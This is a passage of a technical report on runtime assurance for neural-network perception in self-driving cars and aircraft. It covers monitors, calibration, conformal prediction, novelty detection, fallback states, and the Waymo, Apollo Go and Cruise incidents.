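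Architectures 5 and 6 differ only slightly. In both, a second perception system may detect a pedestrian that the first has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby give architecture 6 some credit because it compares the two systems' results and combines them into one model. However, they say engineers have no feasible way to validate that two perception systems fail independently. Nagao and Machida measured overlapping errors among object detectors, which is a good reason to give architecture 6 only a little credit.

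### The dilemma and the nuclear answer

A designer can add a backup guard to a complex component. For a car, the obvious one is an emergency brake that uses radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and brakes when the gap becomes too short. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for such a system within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour.

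But a guard this simple is crude. It may brake when the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. An emergency brake also covers only some accidents. US rules will require one on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029, but manufacturers build current versions to a lower, voluntary standard. When the American Automobile Association tested these, they helped somewhat in rear-end collisions but did not help when cars hit each other side-on at an intersection.

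A more capable guard could detect danger earlier and respond more gently. But it would need a neural network to recognise more of what is on the road, and engineers could not then assure the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as "torn" between a guard like this, which would be acceptable in use, and one that can be assured but may not be acceptable.

One answer comes from nuclear power plants, which usually have three layers of protection. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. If that is not enough, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system is there to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

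A self-driving car could have a similar middle layer, a second AI system that handles only safety. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. As the car got closer, the emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. Well before then, the middle layer detects an unidentified object that might be dangerous and steers the car into another lane.

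Suppose the main system creates dangerous situations once per 1,000 hours of driving on average, and the middle layer resolves nine out of ten of them. The emergency brake has to act once in 10,000 hours. If the middle layer shares many of the main system's mistakes and resolves only half of the situations, the brake has to act once in 2,000 hours. The ride would be less comfortable, but the safety claim would still depend on the brake. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby can accept modest evidence for the middle layer.

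The brake is an adequate guard only if it covers every serious hazard. A shutdown system can stop a reactor whatever caused the problem, but a forward-looking brake does nothing about a truck approaching from the side. For that hazard, the car has only its two AI layers, which may fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a more optimistic view that the details of a situation hardly matter at the last second, because a car can only brake or swerve. Even then, the guard has to detect the danger and choose the right response.

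Architecture 8 addresses this by using several narrow guards. One might use radar and emergency braking in city traffic, while another looks further ahead on highways and only reduces speed. Running them all at once could cause too many false alarms, so a detector has to select the right one for the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby think this detector will probably need machine learning, but that its task is simple enough for developers to assure. Developers can assure the whole architecture only if they can assure the detector.

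The layers also need to be compatible. The main system has to avoid even a safe manoeuvre if it would set off the emergency brake. Designers therefore can't add a guard to a finished system and expect the system to work as well as before.

### Detecting obstacles without a neural network

The dilemma would be less severe if a guard could perceive more without using AI. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a guard that detects obstacles from LIDAR data with ordinary geometry. They reduced what it has to perceive, because avoiding a collision requires locating obstacles but not identifying them. The guard may underestimate a distance, since this only causes unnecessary braking, but it must not overestimate one by more than a known amount. It can also ignore everything hidden behind a wall it detects. Such a guard would not have had to classify the woman in Tempe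 as a vehicle or a bicycle.

The LIDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, so it records a column of points in each direction. On a flat road, a line from one point to the next is nearly horizontal. Where the beams hit the back of a car, the line turns steeply upwards. The guard treats a point as part of an obstacle if the line's angle changes by more than a threshold, which was 10 degrees in the tests on real data. Bansal and colleagues used the lasers' angles and height above the road to prove how tall an obstacle must be, at a given distance, for the guard to be certain to detect it.

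This also gives a safe speed. If a is the car's deceleration under braking, L is the delay before it brakes and D is the distance available for stopping, then the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and the back of a car as the obstacle, the limit was 17.71 metres a second (about 64 kilometres an hour), which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated LIDAR had a range of 100 metres, but the gaps between its beams widen with distance, so the guard may miss an obstacle much more than 21 metres away. The delay of 0.01 seconds was optimistic, because the longest measured times for obstacle detection and fault handling add up to about 0.048 seconds, but using the longer delay lowers the limit only to about 17.4 metres a second.

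Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting an obstacle again in each frame. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or in the wrong place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the detector had split into several parts. They concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles, but they had judged the doubtful cases themselves.

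They also ran 2,400 simulations at different speeds and distances. In a third of these, they deleted the obstacle from the main system's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the guard did as well as a car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, it had more collisions than such a car, as the formula predicts.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered a woman walking across the road, although the guard might still have braked for her. It also depends on the weather. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze reduces the LIDAR's range to a tenth, or 10 metres in the simulation, which lowers the safe speed to about 12 metres a second. Dense fog reduces the range to 1 metre, and because the nearest point at which a beam reached the ground was 3.9 metres away, the proof would no longer apply at any speed. The guard also can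 only brake, and it can't work out that hitting a deer may be safer than stopping in front of a truck.

The guard also brakes for obstacles close to the car's lane but not in it. To reduce this braking, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the guard use some of the AI's output, which designers of such systems normally forbid. The guard still detects obstacles with geometry, but it uses the AI's lane detection to decide how to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

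The main tests simulated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. Each system had ten runs per scenario. With an obstacle in its lane, the car collided in every run when the AI drove alone and stopped in every run with either the older or the newer guard. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, there were no collisions, but the car finished its route in only one run with the older guard, compared with seven with the newer one. In a separate simulator, the guard sent the obstacle's position to the AI planner so it could try another route before the guard braked, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

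Bansal and colleagues prove that the newer guard, which uses lane detection, keeps the original guarantee, which covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. The guard must not use any AI output that the obstacle detector relies on, because one fault could then make both fail. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, neither guard gives a guarantee, but the newer one is more likely to let an unsafe plan through. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe plan with probability 0.5, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.8, and a lane error makes the newer guard fail with probability 0.5. When both errors occur, the chance of an unsafe plan is 0.5 with the older guard, 0.7 with the newer one and 0.9 with no guard.

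How much this matters depends on how often the two fail together. The proof counts lane detection as independent because neither function uses the other's output, but their failures could still be correlated. In the experiment, a single end-to-end driving network produced both outputs from the same camera and LIDAR data, so an unfamiliar road or bad light could plausibly affect both. The researchers assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, and did not test such a case.

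### What aviation would require of the monitor

Aviation rules already set how far a monitor can relax the requirements on the component it checks. Fenn and colleagues examined what these rules would mean for a learned function. With conventional software, a designer can develop a simple monitor to level A, the strictest assurance level, and the complex function it checks only to level C. The same division is possible between a main function and its backup if they are independent enough.

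A backup alone is a poor fit for a neural network because the standard pattern requires the main function to detect its own failure, shut itself down and alert the backup. A missing output is easy to notice, but a plausible wrong output is not, and Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that perception networks can diagnose themselves. They therefore consider combining the backup with a monitor and examine where the monitor could get its information.

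If a monitor checks the network's inputs, engineers must understand the network well enough to say which inputs will cause trouble. If it checks the outputs, they must define what a safe output is. They could also give the monitor its own sensors to detect conditions in which the network performs badly, such as low light for a network trained on well-lit images, but this works only for causes of failure they already know about. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are often neural networks themselves, so they need guarding too.

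An experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft uses neural networks to issue advice in most situations and a conventional lookup table where the networks are known to perform poorly. Fenn and colleagues point out that a table that could serve as a safe backup everywhere could also do the whole job. The networks are still useful because they need less memory and power than a full table would. But since the networks and the table are each solely responsible for their share of the inputs, the networks have to meet the same assurance requirements as the whole system.

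Fenn and colleagues accept that runtime assurance works well in aviation and that the established patterns "remain valid in principle" for learned functions. For a level A system, however, current rules require that developers assure the learned function to at least level C, that the monitor correctly detect all of the function's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and that none of those failures disable the monitor. Isolating the monitor from the network, as the pendulum and the rover did, can meet the last requirement. Fenn and colleagues doubt that the other two are feasible, because there is no accepted way to assure a neural network to level C and nobody can list all the ways it might fail.

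The pendulum's monitor did not need a list of the network's possible mistakes, because any mistake that mattered would show up in the angles and speeds. A monitor that cannot detect the hazard directly has to rely on signs in the network's behaviour that something is wrong.

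## Detecting at run time that the component is wrong

When a program crashes, its output stops, and a watchdog can detect this within moments. Fenn and colleagues describe guidewords that safety engineers use to identify how a component can fail. Its output may never arrive, arrive when it isn't needed, arrive too early or too late, or have the wrong value. A watchdog can also catch late outputs, and a range check catches some wrong values, such as a battery charge of 130%.

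Neither check would catch the error if a network labeled a scooter rider as a pedestrian with a score of 0.97. The label arrives on time and in the right format, and the score is within its range. The processor and the software have worked as designed, so a self-test would find no defect. To detect failures like this, designers have to look for indirect signs of error.

Run-time detection mainly uses three signals. The first is confidence, a number that the component outputs with each result. The second comes from a novelty detector, which estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The third comes from an operating-domain detector, which checks whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for. These signals can conflict, as the table shows for a driving system intended only for freeways in daylight.

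| Situation | Confidence | Novelty detector | Operating-domain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant shape that could be a person or a post | Low | No alarm | No alarm |
| A kind of vehicle missing from the training data | Often high | Should raise an alarm | No alarm |
| A freeway at night, if the training data included night images | High | No alarm | Should raise an alarm |
| A pedestrian in good light whom the network happens to miss | No score, because there is no box | No alarm | No alarm |

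None of the three signals reveals the missed pedestrian in the last row. Fenn and colleagues use the term "surprises" for such inputs, which resemble the training data but which the network still gets wrong. It is hard to specify a monitor for something that nobody expected.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually calculates its confidence by applying the softmax function to its scores. If there are only two classes and "pedestrian" scores 4 points higher than the other, the confidence is 98%. This figure is calculated only from the scores, and the network may be right much less often than that.

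Confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of being right. To measure the calibration error, engineers sort N test outputs into bins by confidence. For each bin b, they compare the average confidence with the share of correct outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in the bin. Suppose a network gives 800 outputs with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and 200 outputs with an average confidence of 60%, of which 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04.

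Developers can often reduce this error without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by a constant T before applying the softmax function. With T = 2, the 4-point lead becomes a 2-point lead, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before. The National Academies point out that this kind of correction needs very little data because it has only one or two parameters to set. But the data must closely match what the component will receive in use.

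Some systems can keep correcting themselves while in use. For example, a car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check the prediction against the actual path a few seconds later. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that for more complex outputs, such as the shape and volume of a tumour, developers still calibrated uncertainty case by case and lacked a general method.

Calibrated confidence is useful to a planner. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and move closer, which may give the camera a better view. At night, the car can also turn up its headlights.

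A calibration error of zero doesn't guarantee that confidence will reveal mistakes. A network that is right on 90% of images and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Averaging over all test images can also hide dangerous conditions. For example, a network that always reports 95% confidence might be right 97% of the time by day and 77% of the time at night. If a tenth of the test images come from night drives, its overall accuracy is 95% and its calibration error is again zero.

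Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run several slightly different versions of a network and measure how much they disagree. Serban and colleagues did this with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each run. Disagreement is meant to reveal gaps in the training data rather than noise in the image. But all the versions learned from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer, just as the redundant detectors can all miss scooters.

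### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, rather than a single label, that contains the true one with a chosen probability. This guarantee is mathematical and doesn't depend on the network's own confidence being calibrated. The National Academies give the example of three photographs of fox squirrels, each with a 99% prediction set that includes "fox squirrel".

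To build such sets, developers take n labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. They give each example a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the true label, so a high score means that the network did badly. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as a threshold, where α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is

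P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 examples and α = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.93, the set includes every label to which the network gives at least 7% confidence. If the network gives a new image 80% for pedestrian, 15% for cyclist and 5% for post, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, and the planner can allow for both.

The guarantee assumes that past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 999 examples and the new image is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces larger sets, which are safe though they may be of little use to a planner.

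The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same mix as the 999 examples. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, for example when electric scooters appear on the streets. The guarantee then no longer holds, but the output may not change, and the set may contain only one label, which is wrong. An attacker who chooses the input also breaks the assumption.

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. If 1% of images show people in wheelchairs and the prediction sets miss every one of them, coverage can still be 99%. Mistakes may also come in long runs, since successive images from a camera are very similar. A planner might cope with one mistake in every hundred images, but not with a minute of continuous mistakes in every hundred minutes.

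### Replacing an uncertain value with a safe one

A system can also use uncertainty to decide how cautious it should be. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, proposed four patterns that replace an uncertain value with a safe one before the rest of the system uses it. Their example is a vehicle that follows another closely in a platoon and has to keep a safe gap. If the grip of the tyres limits how hard the lead vehicle can brake, the gap must be at least

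d = S − v² / (2μg),

where S is the follower's stopping distance, v is the lead vehicle's speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ is the friction coefficient of the road under the lead vehicle. S includes the distance the follower covers before it reacts, when it may still be accelerating.

Good grip under the lead vehicle is dangerous for the follower because the lead vehicle can then stop very quickly. A conventional design would therefore always assume the highest possible friction coefficient, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1. At that value, a lead vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second would stop in 18.5 metres. With a reliable upper bound of 0.83, the shortest possible stopping distance would be 24.6 metres, and the follower could drive about 6 metres closer.

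Suppose a neural network estimates the friction of a wet road at 0.64, and the true value is normally distributed around this estimate with a standard deviation of 0.04. The component adds a margin and reports 0.82, which the true value has a 3.4 in a million chance of exceeding. In the simulation by Groß and colleagues, the acceptable limit is 1 in a million when the vehicle drives unsupervised and 10 in a million when a driver supervises it. The table shows the friction value each pattern would use and the average gap in their simulation for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

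| Pattern | Rule | Unsupervised | Supervised | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always use the worst case | 1.10 | 1.10 | 14.67 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | Use the reported value if its uncertainty is within a fixed limit, otherwise the worst case | 1.10 | 1.10 | 12.65 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | The same, but the limit depends on the situation | 1.10 | 0.82 | 12.31 m |
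| Safety margin selector | Use the lowest value whose uncertainty is within a fixed limit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10.64 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | The same, but the limit depends on the situation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 10.36 m |

The two supervisors receive one value and one uncertainty, so a report that narrowly misses the limit is useless. The margin selectors receive the whole distribution and can choose a slightly higher value, which explains most of their advantage. An uncertainty estimate fixed before deployment achieved much less, with an average gap of 13.73 metres.

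The best pattern shortened the gap by 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, it still saved 4.3 metres, but that was only 13% of a much longer gap. These figures come from assumed distributions rather than a trained network or a real road. The assumed frequencies of dry weather, rain, snow and ice also add up to 465 days a year, so the averages are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. The patterns don't help if the estimate is too uncertain. At an estimated friction of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin needed for a limit of 1 in a million exceeds 1.1, and the system returns to the worst case.

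### Tracing uncertainty through an architecture

Real systems have more than one uncertain value. Designers could divide the acceptable uncertainty among them, but each value would face a stricter limit, and the system would have to assume the worst case more often. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying a pattern to the result, in this case the safe gap. That requires a model of how uncertainty passes from one component to the next.

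Serban and colleagues' method for comparing driving architectures uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each component to those that affect it. Each component has a table with the probability that its uncertainty is high, given the state of everything that feeds into it. The researchers filled in these tables by running trained neural networks on test images of city streets.

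In the design with separate networks, suppose conditions are noisy for all three perception tasks but the training data have no relevant gaps. The tables then give a 57% probability of high uncertainty for object detection, 51% for depth estimation and 11% for labelling pixels. The probability that the planner's uncertainty is high is 34% if one of these tasks is uncertain, 66% if two are, and 100% if all three are. Combining these cases gives a probability of about 40% that planning is uncertain, which rises to 100% if the training data also have gaps for all three tasks.

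This calculation helps engineers choose a design. It uses averages over a test set, whereas a car would need values for the image in front of it. Serban and colleagues left a method that covers both to future work. The separate design also has no arrow between noise in one task and noise in another, although heavy rain could affect all three tasks at once. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that their work also doesn't yet account for dependence between components, or between one moment and the next.

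The tables also show that, in the design with a shared network, a threshold low enough to catch every mistake in the test data marked 16% of test examples as too noisy for object detection, including some that the network got right. Serban and colleagues chose this threshold for a safety-critical system, but a car that slowed down for one image in six would be hard to use.

### What the replacement patterns take for granted

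Fenn and colleagues examined the four patterns for use in aircraft and found several requirements that Groß and colleagues had not made explicit. One is that engineers must be able to establish a safe worst-case value independently of the network. They can derive one for friction from physics. For a pedestrian detector, the worst case is a pedestrian directly in front of the car, and a system that assumed this whenever it was uncertain would keep stopping.

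The uncertainty estimate must also be trustworthy. In the wet-road example, the margin selector chose 0.83 based on an estimated standard deviation of 0.04. If the standard deviation is actually 0.06, the true friction exceeds 0.83 almost 800 times in a million instead of once. Checking such a small probability takes a lot of data. Conformal prediction could replace the assumption of a normal distribution, but it would need at least 999,999 labelled examples to give a useful limit at 1 in a million. Fenn and colleagues are most concerned about networks that are wrong with high confidence, which can happen with adversarial examples and after a distribution shift. In those cases, the supervisor would pass on the wrong value.

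One objection to the adaptive patterns is that judging the situation is often a perception problem itself. Some conditions are easy to measure, such as whether the car is moving slowly enough that a collision would do little harm. It is harder to establish whether a driver is supervising. The Uber test car in Tempe had a driver on board who was not watching the road. If a network has to judge the driver's attention, that network's perception must also be assured, which is the same problem the pattern was supposed to address.

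Aviation rules require safety margins partly to allow for adverse conditions that nobody has foreseen, but these patterns give up some of that margin for better performance. A gap based on a friction of 1.1 also happens to protect against other problems. If the follower's brakes achieve only 5 metres per second squared when the designers assumed 6, the follower needs 6.7 metres more to stop from 20 metres per second. The 6 metres saved on the wet road would have covered most of that.

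Groß and colleagues argue that always assuming the worst case would make performance unacceptable, especially in low-risk situations. That is a fair reason to use the patterns for truck spacing, if the designers account for weak brakes and similar problems separately. Fenn and colleagues think the patterns in their current form are unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions. They also warn that many small reductions in margin can add up until a system operates at a much higher risk than its regulators approved.

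### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since confidence is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data, designers can add a detector for those inputs. Many such detectors use the network's features, the numbers that it computes internally before it chooses an output. One common method measures how far a new input's features z lie from the average m of the training data:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m).

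The matrix C describes how the features vary and how they are related. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the new input and the average. If the average is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the new input is 18, then D is 4, and the detector might raise an alarm.

Another method uses the scores s₁, s₂ and so on that the network gives to the classes. It combines them into an energy score:

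E = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

Familiar inputs tend to produce a high score for at least one class, and therefore a low energy. Suppose one image has scores of 10, 5 and 5, and another has 5, 0 and 0. The softmax function gives both a confidence of 98.7%, because the differences between the scores are the same. But their energies are about −10 and −5, so a detector with a threshold of −7 would accept the first image and flag the second.

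The threshold is hard to choose because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something new, and the detector flags 95% of these images but also 5% of the familiar ones. In 10,000 images, it raises about 500 false alarms and one correct alarm. At ten images a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the new objects.

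The network can also fail to distinguish a new object from familiar ones. The National Academies call networks "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. A network trained to tell pedestrians from cars may need little more than an object's height and width. It would then compute almost the same features for a scooter rider as for a pedestrian, and the distance D would be close to zero. Developers try to prevent this by training on more varied data, but they cannot be sure they have included every way a new object might differ.

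Novelty detectors are hard to test because once a team has collected images of a new kind of object, it will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer new. The National Academies suggest keeping some kinds of object out of the training data and measuring how often the detector flags them. A team might withhold tractors, wheelchairs and motorcycles and find that the detector flags 98% of them. But this result applies to scooters only if they differ from the training data in similar ways.

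The National Academies conclude that the validity of novelty detectors depends on assumptions that "cannot be checked prior to deployment". This applies to both a detector's measured error rate and any probability of novelty it reports. An engineer can show that a detector works on the novelties the team thought of, but a safety case requires it to work on novelties the team did not think of. The National Academies also found few public datasets for any kind of safety-critical learning as of 2025, and called for benchmarks for both novelty detection and operating-domain detection.

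### Detecting the edge of the operating domain

An operating-domain detector has an easier task in one respect, because designers decide where the domain ends. For a system limited to freeways in daylight and good weather, the National Academies suggest using satellite positioning to confirm the road and computer vision to measure the light and look for fog or rain. The system would not drive unless every condition held. Conventional sensors can check some conditions, such as position. But if a learned component has to detect the fog, its errors become the operating-domain detector's errors.

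Developers can also train a classifier to recognise the edge of the domain. They collect examples of all the ways the system could leave the domain, then choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms. The National Academies consider this easier to evaluate than novelty detection, particularly if independent teams decide which departures to collect. The method still assumes that those examples represent the departures that will occur on the road. Fenn and colleagues add that it requires a complete definition of the domain, which is a problem for perception because it is hard to list everything a camera might see, even under a condition as easy to define as "daylight".

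Difficult conditions can also arise well inside a system's domain. The National Academies describe roads as an open world, in which new things keep appearing. They recommend that developers continually collect data on each new thing, retrain the network and change how the system responds.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. The agency called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways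 After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt in California that year.

In a filing to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo had explained earlier cases of its cars entering construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In six events in April, its cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the system may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

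The two explanations call for different remedies. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, a better detector could help. If it recognises the zone but gives more weight to another hazard, the planner is responding badly to a correct detection. A novelty detector might not have helped in either case, since cones and closure signs are common on American roads.

Waymo's June update addressed both possibilities. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones, which doesn't require the car to recognise a cone, and made more remote assistance available if a car entered one. All 3,871 affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

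The November entries happened after these changes, so the changes were not sufficient. Their cause is less clear, and the explanation for the spring incidents may not apply to them. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo filed a new recall within days of the ban. Waymo referred only to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. It was still developing a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the problem.

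Another Waymo recall more clearly involved a failure after detection. In a filing from May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps as an interim measure. That kept cars away from likely floods, but Waymo still had to work out how a car should respond to one it had already detected.

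## Whether there is a safe state to fall back to

Waymo's trouble with flooded lanes shows that a system needs a safe way to respond to a danger as well as a way to detect it. A halted train or a red railway signal can stay that way until help arrives, but an aircraft in flight has to keep working. Self-driving cars fall in between, because stopping is safe at the kerb but hazardous in the fast lane of a motorway.

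### Where a car stops

Regulations require an automated car that can no longer drive itself to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over or simply stopping. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016, the standard behind the term, requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be minimal. Kröger and Brettin (2026) write in *Automated vehicles* that such a stop isn't necessarily a safe state. They cite earlier work that judges stops by how often cars make them, how dangerous the position is, and how reliably someone resolves the situation.

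*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stopping caused trouble. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Another car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual approach equates less motion with less risk, and that this holds only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Their cases don't show how often stopping causes harm or how many collisions it prevents.

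Stopping is worse when many cars do it at once. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, with minor collisions but no injuries. The Republic reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

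### A backup that does less

Developers often choose a neural network because no conventional program does the task as well, so a conventional backup will be less capable. Fenn and colleagues note that the backup may only approximate the main function, or let the aircraft "limp home". Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often the system has to use the backup.

An investigation report published by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) describes the series of fallbacks it gave its cars. After a tolerable fault, a car could finish its trip under stricter limits. After a more serious one, it pulled over. If the car lost part of its main driving system, it slowed to a stop while avoiding places such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it stopped in its lane. Each successive fallback needed less of the system to work but could leave the car in a worse place.

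A limited fallback also becomes impractical when it is used often. If a car stops for five minutes after every alarm and has one alarm per hour of driving, it spends about 8% of its time standing still.

### How false alarms limit a monitor

A more sensitive monitor detects more errors but also causes more needless stops. Assume a monitor gives the network's output a danger score ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and stops the car if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for correct outputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for dangerous errors have the same spread but a mean of 4.

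If the designer allows one needless stop an hour, the monitor can flag a correct output at most once in 36,000 checks. That puts the threshold at 4.03, slightly above the average score for a dangerous error, so a single check detects only 49% of those errors.

The stops can also cause accidents. Assume also that the network makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, that the error leads to an accident unless the monitor detects it at the first check, and that a stop after a correct detection is safe. With one needless stop an hour, the monitor prevents 0.49 accidents in 10,000 hours but causes 10,000 needless stops. It makes the car safer only if fewer than about 1 in 20,000 of those stops causes an accident.

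| Needless stops allowed | Dangerous errors detected | Needless stops that may cause an accident before the monitor does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 86% | 1 in 700,000 |
| One an hour | 49% | 1 in 20,000 |
| One in 100 hours | 16% | 1 in 640 |

A train's monitor can be much more sensitive than the monitor of a car in fast traffic, because halting a train needlessly rarely hurts anyone. The car needs a less sensitive monitor, which misses more real dangers.

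Designers can improve this trade-off by requiring several alarms in a row before the car stops. If three are required and the monitor's errors are independent from one check to the next, it can detect 82% of dangerous errors with one needless stop in 100 hours. But successive camera images are very similar, so the real gain would be smaller. Waiting for two more checks also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels another 6 metres.

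### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then started moving again to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

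The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what the car's systems had recognised, in an analysis that Cruise published with its report.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds before | The pedestrian and the Nissan, on paths that could meet | That the Nissan might hit her |
| 2 to 0.3 seconds before | A pedestrian, but only intermittently | Her continuous path |
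| 0.25 seconds before | Occupied space ahead, which triggered braking | That a pedestrian occupied it |
| At impact | A collision | That the collision was at the front |
| 1.8 seconds after, as it moved off | That it should stop in the outermost lane | That it was already there, and that she was underneath |
| 3.8 to 5.8 seconds after | Wheel slip, then a mismatch between wheel speeds | That her body was causing them |

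Just before the collision, the LIDAR sensors the car used to track nearby objects detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the collision detector wrongly placed her at the side of the car. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

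The mismatch between wheel speeds eventually put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Comparing wheel speeds doesn't require perceiving the road, so this check still worked after perception had failed.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact. By Exponent's own calculation, the car could have avoided her if it had braked when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

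The Cruise car's fallback failed because it depended on the same model of the surroundings as normal driving. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) formally requires a fail-safe manoeuvre to reach the minimal risk condition within a finite time and to satisfy the safety constraints throughout. The car could check those constraints only against its model, which did not include the pedestrian under the car. The A310's flap brakes, by contrast, needed no information about the aircraft's surroundings to hold the flaps in place.

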